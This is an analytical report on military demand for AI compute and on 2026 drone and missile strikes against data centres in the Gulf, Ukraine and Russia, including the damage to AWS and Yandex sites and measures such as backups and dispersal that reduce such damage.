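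Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the boldest claim, that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would bring complete dominance over states without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to build superintelligence, says the advantage would have to be large enough to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. No existing system comes close to removing another state's nuclear deterrent, so Aschenbrenner's claim rests on a forecast.

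Some of the most vocal support comes from companies that sell AI. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the leaders of Congress that compute is "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future". He asked for a government compute reserve, comparable to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, because models improve within months while new data centres take much longer to build. His point about timing is true, but OpenAI would gain customers from the policy.

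### What else can run short

Sceptics reply that something other than compute will limit an army first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that AI is not a weapon but supports or automates other functions, and expresses doubt that models can handle the unfamiliar situations war produces. It also criticises military AI for relying more on promises than on demonstrated success. That criticism was fairer in April 2025 than it is now, since Maven has since been used in a 38-day air campaign. The doubt about unfamiliar situations remains, because Iran's fixed sites were among the most familiar kinds of target.

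The American budget is a good guide to what the Pentagon thinks is scarce. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, $47.0 billion for munitions, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Of the drone money, $13.5 billion would go on moving and supplying drones under attack, $4.3 billion on people and training, and $4.5 billion, about a twelfth of the total, on software that lets drones work together. This spread of spending suggests that the Pentagon considers compute important but does not believe it decides wars.

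Organisational problems can leave government agencies short of compute even in a country with plenty of chips. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Yet in May 2026 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of power. The agencies had not set aside enough money for suitable buildings, and a cloud provider cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre for secret work.

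The White House approved a $9 billion request to fix this, subject to congressional approval, and shifted $800 million to speed up purchases. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, which also runs on older chips. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) blames the government's slow adoption of AI on dysfunctional procurement and the shortage of classified compute. The Pentagon similarly described its GPU clusters as scattered when it requested $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal programme, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

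### The test of Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, small attack drones have benefited most from the computers they carry on board. By Kateryna Bondar's figures, guidance modules let the same number of drones hit 3.5 to eight times as many targets. That is a large military advantage from very little compute, and more servers in a distant data centre would not have helped a drone that had lost its radio link. An army still needs a supply of drones, because each hit uses one up.

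In the Iran campaign, the side with far more AI compute struck a thousand targets on the first day. This doesn't show that the extra compute gave it an advantage, because one server can read the files on that many targets in about an hour. The daily average over the whole campaign was about a third of the first day's total, and a lack of servers is unlikely to explain the slowdown. American commanders may have run short of weapons or good targets, or may have chosen to slow down, but the public record does not settle which.

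The budget request does show that the war used up munitions. It includes $4.8 billion for 373 interceptors for the THAAD missile-defence system, partly to replace those fired in the previous year. Iran, with a tiny share of the world's AI compute, had launched thousands of missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. The defenders shot down most of them, but each interception used a missile that took months to make.

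In the Minab school strike, a faster computer working from the same out-of-date database would have recommended the same site. Comparing every proposed target with recent satellite images might have caught the error, but a dozen servers could do that kind of work in bulk, so a shortage of compute does not explain why nobody did it.

Neither war tested the strongest argument for compute. Ukraine and Russia use mostly small models, and the United States has published almost nothing about cyber operations against Iran. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers a hypothesis for others to test: increases in compute are more closely tied to particular risks in military systems than in AI generally, so treaties might limit compute.

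### What China's military is trying to buy

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has not fought a war with modern AI, but it publishes many of its tenders, which show the chips it wants. In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, summarises more than 3,800 procurement records from the PLA and other government bodies between 2019 and 2025. More than 540 of the records name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them, and the faster H100 in 58.

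Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA does not need American chips and could not rely on them. PLA tenders are evidence against the first claim. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with the help of language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information from documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units sought DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and spread propaganda.

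Many of these purchases are small. Sixteen H100s fill two servers. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. One 2024 tender sought 10 million processor-core hours, which about 1,140 cores running continuously would supply in a year.

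The largest contract that WireScreen documents is much bigger, at about $55 million for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Assuming eight accelerators per node, the cluster would hold about 3,800. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would provide close to the compute that 100,000 agents would need, and about a twenty-fifth of what a frontier training run uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it is confident only in the order of magnitude. The cluster would be roughly 0.1% of that total.

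These records give an uncertain minimum, because secret purchases do not appear in public tenders and requested chips are not always delivered. WireScreen found units that obtained chips through shell companies, but also failed tenders and suppliers who could not get the chips. The PLA can also use chips without buying them. Its logistics force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time in a Chinese commercial data centre. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot measure from their documents how much American hardware the PLA uses. They also find many tenders that require Chinese technology.

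Some of the demand has little to do with AI. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force specified that its new GPU servers had to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of them. Tom's Hardware reports that the buyers also include units that work on simulations of nuclear explosions. Its article relays a newspaper account of what appear to be the same 3,800 records, so it adds detail but no independent confirmation.

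The tenders show that the PLA values advanced chips and has made some effort to get them, but not that the chips have made it better at fighting. Much of what the PLA requests, such as translation and document analysis, would run on a few servers.

### What a shortage would hurt

Chips are scarce in 2026 even for the companies that can pay most. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on new AI data centres. A shortage would hurt armed forces most in training frontier models, and next in running large fleets of agents. Both need thousands of fast chips at once, and an army with half the chips could run roughly half the agents. A shortage would also make it harder to run the largest new models on secret networks, as American spy agencies found.

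A shortage of data-centre chips would hardly affect drone guidance, which needs only a cheap module. At worst, it would slow down object detection, translation and the reading of reports. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured small language models on a single RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming. The slowest, with about 7 billion parameters, produced 57 tokens a second. At that speed, ten such cards could write a 500-token summary of each of the 100,000 documents in the targeting example in about a day, not counting the time the model needs to read the documents. A model that small makes more mistakes than a large one, so the army would have to accept less accurate results or have analysts spend more time on the work.

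A compute shortage in civilian industry can also affect an army later, because the army uses models that industry builds. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA relies on commercial laboratories for its best models, some of them trained on American chips. Slowing those laboratories would therefore slow the PLA's future systems, but the models it has already downloaded would keep working on the chips it has.

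## Which data centres have been attacked in war, and with what effect?

Before 2026, attacks on data centres mostly came over the network, with spies stealing data and hackers wiping it. In 2024, according to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers destroyed the data in a centre linked to Russia's armed forces. In 2026, drones and missiles hit data centres in two wars. Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the owners, who want to reassure customers, and from the attackers, who want to look effective.

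### The Gulf and Iran

Before dawn on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that AWS described these two as "directly struck" but said a drone had landed near its third damaged site, in Bahrain. The usual count of three strikes may therefore include a miss.

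AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. All three sites went offline. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in banking and payments. SMEX, a digital-rights group, also lists the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, and the business-software company Snowflake among the customers that lost service. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual cloud backup arrangements failed because the drones damaged several sites at once. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, AWS concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered in other regions.

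The evidence for later attacks is more uneven. The table combines dates from Georgia Tech, which relays newspaper reports; the trade site ICT Business, which cites the conflict monitor ACLED; and Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

| Date in 2026 | Site and owner | Weapon | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
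| 11 March | Data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile, apparently American or Israeli | One newspaper, via Georgia Tech |
| 1 April | Amazon data centre, Bahrain | Drone | One newspaper, via Georgia Tech |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Not stated | Iranian state media only, via Georgia Tech |
| 18 and 21 July | Site at Askar, Bahrain, which the telecoms operator Batelco runs and which hosts AWS equipment | Cruise missiles on 21 July | The Revolutionary Guard, via Altawell; ACLED and satellite images, via ICT Business |
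| 24 July | Site at Zallaq, Bahrain | Unspecified projectiles | ACLED and satellite images, via ICT Business |

The July strikes came despite a memorandum that the United States and Iran had signed in June to end the war. The Revolutionary Guard claimed that its missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain and released satellite pictures as proof. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg News then checked independent images from the European Space Agency, which have a lower resolution but show damage at both Zallaq and Askar. These images support Iran's claim of a hit, but not its claim to have destroyed the infrastructure.

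Amazon's customers hardly noticed when several cruise missiles hit its data centre in Bahrain in July. The company had long since moved its customers to sites outside the conflict, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The missiles therefore seem to have caused less disruption than a few cheap drones did in March.

Reports disagree about how many sites the two sides hit. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports at least five by early August, which could be two in the UAE, two in Bahrain and one in Tehran. But SMEX cites reports of at least two in Tehran, one of them allegedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. It also mentions damage to a UAE site of the British operator Pure DC, which may be one of those that AWS reported. Counting that site separately and adding Oracle's site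 in Dubai gives the highest plausible total, eight.

The dates conflict too. Goldman places the first attack in Bahrain on 30 April, but this cannot be right because AWS reported damage there on 2 March. SMEX mentions further hits on Bahrain in March and April, while Georgia Tech mentions only the one on 1 April. It is also unclear who carried out the Tehran strikes. Goldman writes that the United States hit an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks, while SMEX attributes the Tehran strikes to American and Israeli forces together.

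Iran has threatened many more sites than it has hit. Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure" in the region. Goldman counts 29 targets and SMEX about 30, including sites of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened at least a dozen American companies by name, and the drone hit Amazon's cloud facility in Bahrain the next day. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed.

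### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia began its campaign against Ukrainian data centres on 23 September 2026, when it destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. MiroHost had already reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, so only about one client in 20 was affected, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation. By early October Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* names five of them: MiroHost, Virtual Systems, CosmoNova, DataGroup and CityHost.

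Russia's defence ministry names other targets and gives a military reason for most of them. The list below comes from *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site CNews.

| When | Site | What Russia says Ukraine used it for |
|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing military intelligence |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanging the defence ministry's internet traffic |
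| September | United DC | International links for the intelligence services |
| Late September | Kyivstar's office and the Parkovy telecoms centre | CNews gives no reason |
| Late September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | High-speed internet for the army |
| Early October | UkrSibbank, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Communications, and internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

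No company appears on both lists, probably partly because hosting companies rent space in other firms' buildings, so one strike can hit several companies at once, and nobody has published a reliable count of buildings. CNews relies on the ministry's claims about the military uses. Kyivstar and Vodafone are mobile operators with ordinary subscribers, and UkrSibbank is a commercial bank, so these sites served civilians even if they also had military uses.

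The weapons and the damage are also poorly documented. Tom's Hardware mentions missiles in the early attacks, and the ministry says it used drones against Dnipro. After the hits on Kyivstar and Parkovy, some Ukrainian internet and hosting providers had trouble serving their customers. Nobody had disclosed the damage at Dnipro when CNews published its report.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

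Ukraine responded with drone attacks between 8 and 11 October on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. The first raid started a large fire at Yandex's site in Sasovo, Ryazan region, and the company shut the site down. Users reported trouble with Yandex's mail, file storage and payment services. Russian Railways, T-Bank, the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries, and news outlets including the state agency RIA Novosti also had problems. An outage-reporting website received 58,268 complaints in 24 hours, which gives some idea of the scale but is not a count of the people affected.

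Yandex's servers at Sasovo are in former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool factory whose customers include defence firms, so Tom's Hardware left open whether Ukraine had been aiming at the factory. The raids on two more Yandex sites over the next three days make it much less likely that the factory was the target.

The Kaluga site was attacked next. It covers 1.4 million square feet and has a capacity of 63 megawatts. The attack took several of its modules out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. On the night of 11 October, drones hit the site in Vladimir region, where Yandex confirmed a complete halt. Yandex had then lost the use of all or part of three data centres. It had five in total according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026), or six according to Meduza's *Yandex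 moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Mediasat, citing CNews, reports that rebuilding the three would take up to six months if no new attacks follow.

On 14 October drones struck a data centre in Balakovo, on the Volga, that the state-controlled bank Sberbank is building with the power-grid company Rosseti for 30 billion roubles (about $360 million). The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that photographs suggest damage to the building. The regional governor said that the attack on the city had killed one person and damaged several homes. A Sberbank executive confirmed the hit but said that all the bank's services were running normally. This is plausible even if the damage was serious, since construction was not due to finish until 2027 and the bank has two other data centres in and near Moscow.

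Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) refers to the Balakovo data centre, while Tom's Hardware calls Kaluga the largest. The Balakovo centre covers 55,000 square metres, less than half of Kaluga's area, but Sberbank planned to put Russia's most powerful supercomputer in it.

Attacks spread further that month. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026), citing the business newspaper Kommersant, also reports strikes on sites connected to the social-media company VK and the federal tax service. Strikes in six regions imply at least six sites, but TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) counts only five data centres hit in October.

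### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers?

Yandex trains its language models, including YandexGPT, on its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. According to Tom's Hardware, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo and Galushkin was at Vladimir, so the drones hit the sites of all three. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Yandex can no longer legally buy.

T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, reported that the raids had shut down all three indefinitely. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises that investigation, plausibly attributes the shutdowns to soot from the fires, which entered the racks and caused short circuits because Yandex cools its servers directly with outside air. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined A100s under sanctions would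 take years.

Yandex first commented on the machines on 26 October, saying that they were undamaged and that it had removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes its promise that they would resume work "once brought back online".

Yandex's statement confirms part of T-invariant's account. All three machines were still out of service more than two weeks after the raids, and Yandex gave no date for their return. The dispute is about whether soot or fire ruined any of the chips. No independent expert has reported inspecting them, and Yandex may want to play down the damage to reassure customers and investors. It might also call a server "undamaged" if it only needed a thorough clean. Tom's Hardware rated the chances of survival as low, but it based this on the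 size of the fire.

Moving the machines doesn't show that the buildings are unusable either, because Yandex would also want to move them if it feared another raid. The likeliest explanation is that most of the chips survived and some racks need repair or cleaning, but that is a guess. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three systems are independent, so Yandex could restart them one at a time.

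### How far would the loss set back Russian AI?

The answer depends partly on how far behind Russia already is, and estimates differ widely. Cyprus Mail reports that the models of Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's two leading developers, trail the best American and Chinese ones by up to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of a lag of as much as three to five years.

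These figures probably measure different things. The nine months are the gap between models, and a developer can close some of it by learning from published methods and open-weight models. The longer estimate covers the whole field, where Russia also lacks advanced chips and has lost many engineers since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

If T-invariant is right and Yandex loses half a year of training, the worst case is that Yandex makes no progress while its rivals continue as before. A gap of nine months would then grow to fifteen, and a gap of three to five years would grow by 10% to 17%. If Yandex is right, it loses only the weeks or months that the move takes. In either case, Sberbank's competing GigaChat model doesn't depend on Yandex's machines.

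The machines are also small by current standards. *«Яндекс» спас свои суперкомпьютеры* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their combined speed on Linpack, the standard test for supercomputers, as 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 quadrillion calculations a second. Nvidia rates one A100 at no more than 19.5 trillion such calculations a second, so the three machines must contain at least 2,600 chips. The real number is probably between 3,000 and 4,000, because no cluster reaches its rated speed. That is a few per cent of the number in a leading American training run, which also uses newer chips. Chervonenkis was the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer in 2021, but its speed would now put it 101st.

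Losing even a small supercomputer matters more in a country that can't replace it. Before the sanctions, Yandex and Sberbank bought everything they needed for a supercomputer abroad, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Tom's Hardware expects that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure if it lost its own. That would cost money and make Russian AI development more dependent on China, but would not end it. UA.News's claim that the strikes set Russian AI development back "by years" holds only if the fires ruined many chips and Yandex finds no substitute.

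The Council on Foreign Relations expects a further setback for Russia and almost no effect on the global AI race, which fits these numbers. In the short run, the effect on the front should be even smaller, because Russian drones such as the V2U carry the chips they need on board. The damage to Balakovo could matter more in the long run if it delays the larger supercomputer Sberbank planned to start there in 2027.

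### Did the attackers get what they wanted?

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that the data centres it hit in March supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. It gave two compatible reasons for the July strike. According to Goldman, it cited Amazon's cloud services for American military intelligence. According to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), it also described the strike as revenge for a US attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin.

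Amazon's share of the Pentagon's cloud contract doesn't establish that American forces used these particular buildings. A Georgia Tech article cites researchers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, who point out that US rules require cloud providers to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission. The researchers knew of no such permission for Amazon's sites in the Gulf. The article suggests other motives for the attacks, such as punishing the UAE for its ties with Washington and unsettling the world economy, or that the sites may just have been easy to hit. The Iranian drones and missiles that got past the defences also struck airports and hotels.

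No public evidence shows that the strikes in the Gulf hampered military AI. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but they did not disclose whether the attacks affected their operations. Any disruption did not stop the American air campaign, which went on for another five weeks. The strikes could still have delayed a particular system, which the Pentagon would have good reason not to disclose.

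Russia's claims have the same gap in evidence. Its defence ministry says it hit sites that served Ukraine's army and intelligence services, but CNews reports no military result from any of the strikes, only trouble for internet providers. MiroHost's experience suggests a company with spare capacity abroad can lose a building and keep about 95% of its clients online. A military user that had prepared equally well would probably have done no worse.

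Ukraine says its raids are a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. They also extended a campaign against the Russian economy that had begun in mid-summer with drone attacks on Wildberries and Ozon warehouses. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) gives a narrower aim in its headline. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced activity by bots (automated accounts) on social media, but others soon disputed this.

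The strikes on Yandex were the most effective attacks in this record as economic pressure. They interrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia, and weeks later the company was still working to replace what it had lost. They did not deter Russia from attacking Ukrainian data centres, at least not for long, since Russia struck the one in Dnipro exactly seven weeks after the Balakovo raid. CNews lists no strike on a Ukrainian data centre between early October and the Dnipro attack. Russia may have held back for a while, or the list may be incomplete.

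The strikes also left Russia with little spare computing capacity. TechRadar's sources estimate that customers occupy nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources and that Moscow has about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity, less than the Kaluga site alone. President Vladimir Putin has ordered private operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. Some Russian companies have begun to move work to Kazakhstan or Belarus, though the scale is unknown.

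In the Gulf, the lasting effect may be on investment. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) describes how the region's governments had spent billions of dollars to become a global centre for AI. Pure DC paused all its investment there after its site was damaged. Insurance has become more expensive and sometimes unavailable, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that Iran has threatened by name. It is hard to say how much of this the data-centre strikes caused, because the war also closed airports and hit oil exports, which would have frightened investors anyway. Goldman notes that the Gulf states still have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, so the projects may survive in a different form or at a higher price.

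## Why are data centres hard to protect, and what can reduce the damage?

Operators put many servers on one large site because sharing a power connection, cooling plant and maintenance crew costs less than providing them at many small sites. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones are making this concentration a security risk. One strike on such a site can interrupt a bank, a taxi app and a government office at the same time.

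Connor Martin, who studies technology and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, says data centres are exposed because they are large, fixed in place and full of systems that depend on one another. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a football pitch, and the sites that train leading AI models can be far larger. The United States flew B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026, but a data centre has to stay where its power, water and fibre are. It also usually stands above ground.

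The way a data centre's systems depend on one another matters as much as its size. A site that has lost only its power or cooling can stay shut for some time if replacement parts are expensive or hard to find, as Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* notes. Chips are the hardest parts to replace. Yandex cannot legally buy replacements for its Nvidia A100s, and the UAE had to lobby American officials for permission to buy AI chips in the first place.

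The industry did not plan for attacks from the air. Martin told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centres deal with physical access, which means fences, guards and cameras. Backup generators and sprinklers protect against a failed power line or an overheated cable, but neither they nor the access controls can stop an attack from the air.

### Fire, smoke and water

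Much of the harm to data centres in the Gulf came after the explosions. Firefighting caused water damage, and fire risk forced a power cut, after which the operator had to wait for permission to restore power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike rather than a direct hit.

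Fires also damage data centres in peacetime. In 2021 a fire that began with an equipment failure at a French site of the hosting company OVHcloud knocked out about 3.6 million websites, according to War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025). T-invariant's account of soot in Yandex's racks suggests that smoke can spread the damage well beyond the flames.

Operators can limit such damage with fire walls between halls and air intakes that close when a sensor detects smoke. These measures help a site lose one hall instead of four, but they will not save the hall that is hit. Oleksandr Olshansky, the president of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost, told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct strike by a bomb, missile or drone.

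### Why the spare zones failed

AWS spaces the availability zones of a region so that one fire or flood should not reach two of them. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and that the failures are independent. The chance of losing two or more in the same year is then:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The first term is the chance of losing exactly two zones, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the chance of losing all three. The total is 0.03% a year, or about once in 3,400 years, which is low enough for almost any customer.

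The calculation fails once a single cause can knock out several zones. Suppose each zone still has a 1% yearly risk, but three-quarters of it comes from war. There might be a 1.5% chance each year that war reaches the region, and each zone would then have a 50% chance of being knocked out. If war came, the chance of losing at least two of the three zones would also be 50%, so the yearly chance of such a loss is about 0.75%. That is 25 times the earlier figure, even though the risk to each zone is unchanged. The inputs are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar jump, because a separation of 100 km does little to protect zones from a drone that can cross the Gulf.

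On 1 March the strikes impaired two of the UAE's three zones, so customers who had followed the standard advice and spread their systems over several zones went down along with everyone else. AWS later admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a statement that Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, quotes. (AZ stands for availability zone.)

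Even the loss of one zone disrupted the others. The drones had damaged only one zone in Bahrain, so the software company Kong tried to move its services to the remaining zones. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services in Bahrain were not responding. Kong did not know why. The zones may have relied on shared regional software, or too many customers may have tried to move at once.

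AWS urged its customers to leave both regions immediately. Those in Bahrain had about a month before a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. The database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their systems in Bahrain had stopped and that nobody could change them, move them or restore them from a backup. Customers without a copy elsewhere by then could only wait for AWS.

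AWS had been looking for ways to recover stored data through software without first repairing the buildings, according to its March notice in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. On 15 September it announced that some of the data was beyond recovery. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) shows that the loss covers everything customers kept only in the Bahrain region, which has several zones, and everything they kept only in one of the three UAE zones. News reports often describe the loss more narrowly, as data held only at two sites.

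AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones. Its notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, lists both as affected, so all three UAE zones have been affected. AWS did not say how many customers had been unable to restart in other regions. It promised more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Copies abroad

MiroHost kept about 95% of its clients online after losing its Kyiv site. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere at the time. The company had some warning, because a Russian strike in July had damaged a large data centre in Kyiv and interrupted service from several internet providers. Olshansky says the capacity MiroHost had reserved abroad in effect doubled its available computing power.

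The same arithmetic shows why distance worked for MiroHost, while spare zones failed in the Gulf. In the invented example, a customer has a 0.75% chance each year of losing two zones. If it also keeps a copy on another continent, with an independent 1% chance of loss, the chance of losing the two zones and the distant copy in the same year is about 0.0075%.

Few customers buy that protection. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers offer ways to spread work over distant regions, but that many customers ignore them because of the cost and technical difficulty. Christian notes that remote backups are the customer's responsibility. Some customers did not know that they had anything to back up. Mahmoud Abuwasel, a lawyer who litigates in the UAE, writes in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) that many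 of the exposed companies had no real presence in the Middle East and that their work had merely passed through the region.

Backups also protect data much better than they protect computing power. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on one disk, so a developer can keep copies on every continent for almost nothing. A spare site to run or train the model costs as much as the first one, and in 2026 the chips for it are hard to find. MiroHost could afford to double its capacity because a web host needs ordinary servers. Yandex has not confirmed that it copied its model files off site before the raids, though this is standard practice. If it did, it lost time on its supercomputers but no trained models.

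Data-localisation rules prevent some customers from keeping copies abroad, because certain data, usually government records and other sensitive files, must stay inside the country. Abuwasel describes how these rules spread from ministries to their suppliers, since accountants, logistics firms and software companies must also store data locally to bid for public contracts. A company that complied by keeping its backups in the same region as the originals may have lost both. Moving the data out in an emergency could break the law.

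The rules have a reasonable purpose, which is to stop a foreign court, government or company from reading the data or cutting off access to it. Microsoft showed that a provider can cut off access when it disabled services for an Israeli defence unit. Estonia's compromise is a "data embassy", a set of servers in Luxembourg that hold copies of state records. Estonia controls them under an agreement modelled on diplomatic protection. RUSI cites the data embassy, along with the digital public services that Ukraine kept expanding under Russian attack, as evidence that foreign copies make a state more resilient.

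War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* goes further and warns that governments may mistake local control for resilience and end up with a few fragile sites that are easy to target. Its author leads defence policy for Asia at Microsoft and acknowledges that the company would profit if governments agreed with him. His argument still holds for storage, as the Bahrain losses show, but it is weaker on dependence on foreign providers. RUSI asks whether American clouds are the right place to move data if attackers now single out American companies. Copies abroad also become unreachable if someone cuts the undersea cables. Iran's security chief has threatened both the cables and the data centres.

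### Spreading sites out

An operator can also divide one large site into several small ones, so that each strike does less damage. This suits inference better than training, because a strike on one site would interrupt the whole training run, even with fibre laid in advance as in Epoch AI's 23-site plan. The developer would then have to go back to the last saved version of the model and continue with fewer chips.

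If 5 gigawatts of capacity is split across ten 500-megawatt sites, a successful strike on one removes a tenth of it, while a strike on a single 5-gigawatt campus might remove much more. But ten sites need ten power connections and ten sets of defences, and within a small country they all remain exposed to the same war.

Russia has more room than the Gulf states to spread out its data centres, but has barely used it. Most of its capacity is near Moscow and St Petersburg, within reach of Ukrainian drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Russian media reported as early as 2023 that some companies were considering moving data east of the Urals. Three years later, Yandex still relied on sites close enough together for Ukraine to hit three of them in four days. After the first raid, Yandex Cloud told customers that one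 zone had power problems and advised them to use others, according to The Free Press Journal. Drones then hit two more of its data centres.

### Nets, screens and camouflage

The cheapest protection is a physical barrier. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, suggests putting screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and using nets, which also make the site harder to see from the air. Some Russian operators have begun strengthening the defences around their outdoor equipment. In August the authorities in Moscow reportedly began putting up metal frames for netting around electrical equipment. Russia has also tried smoke screens.

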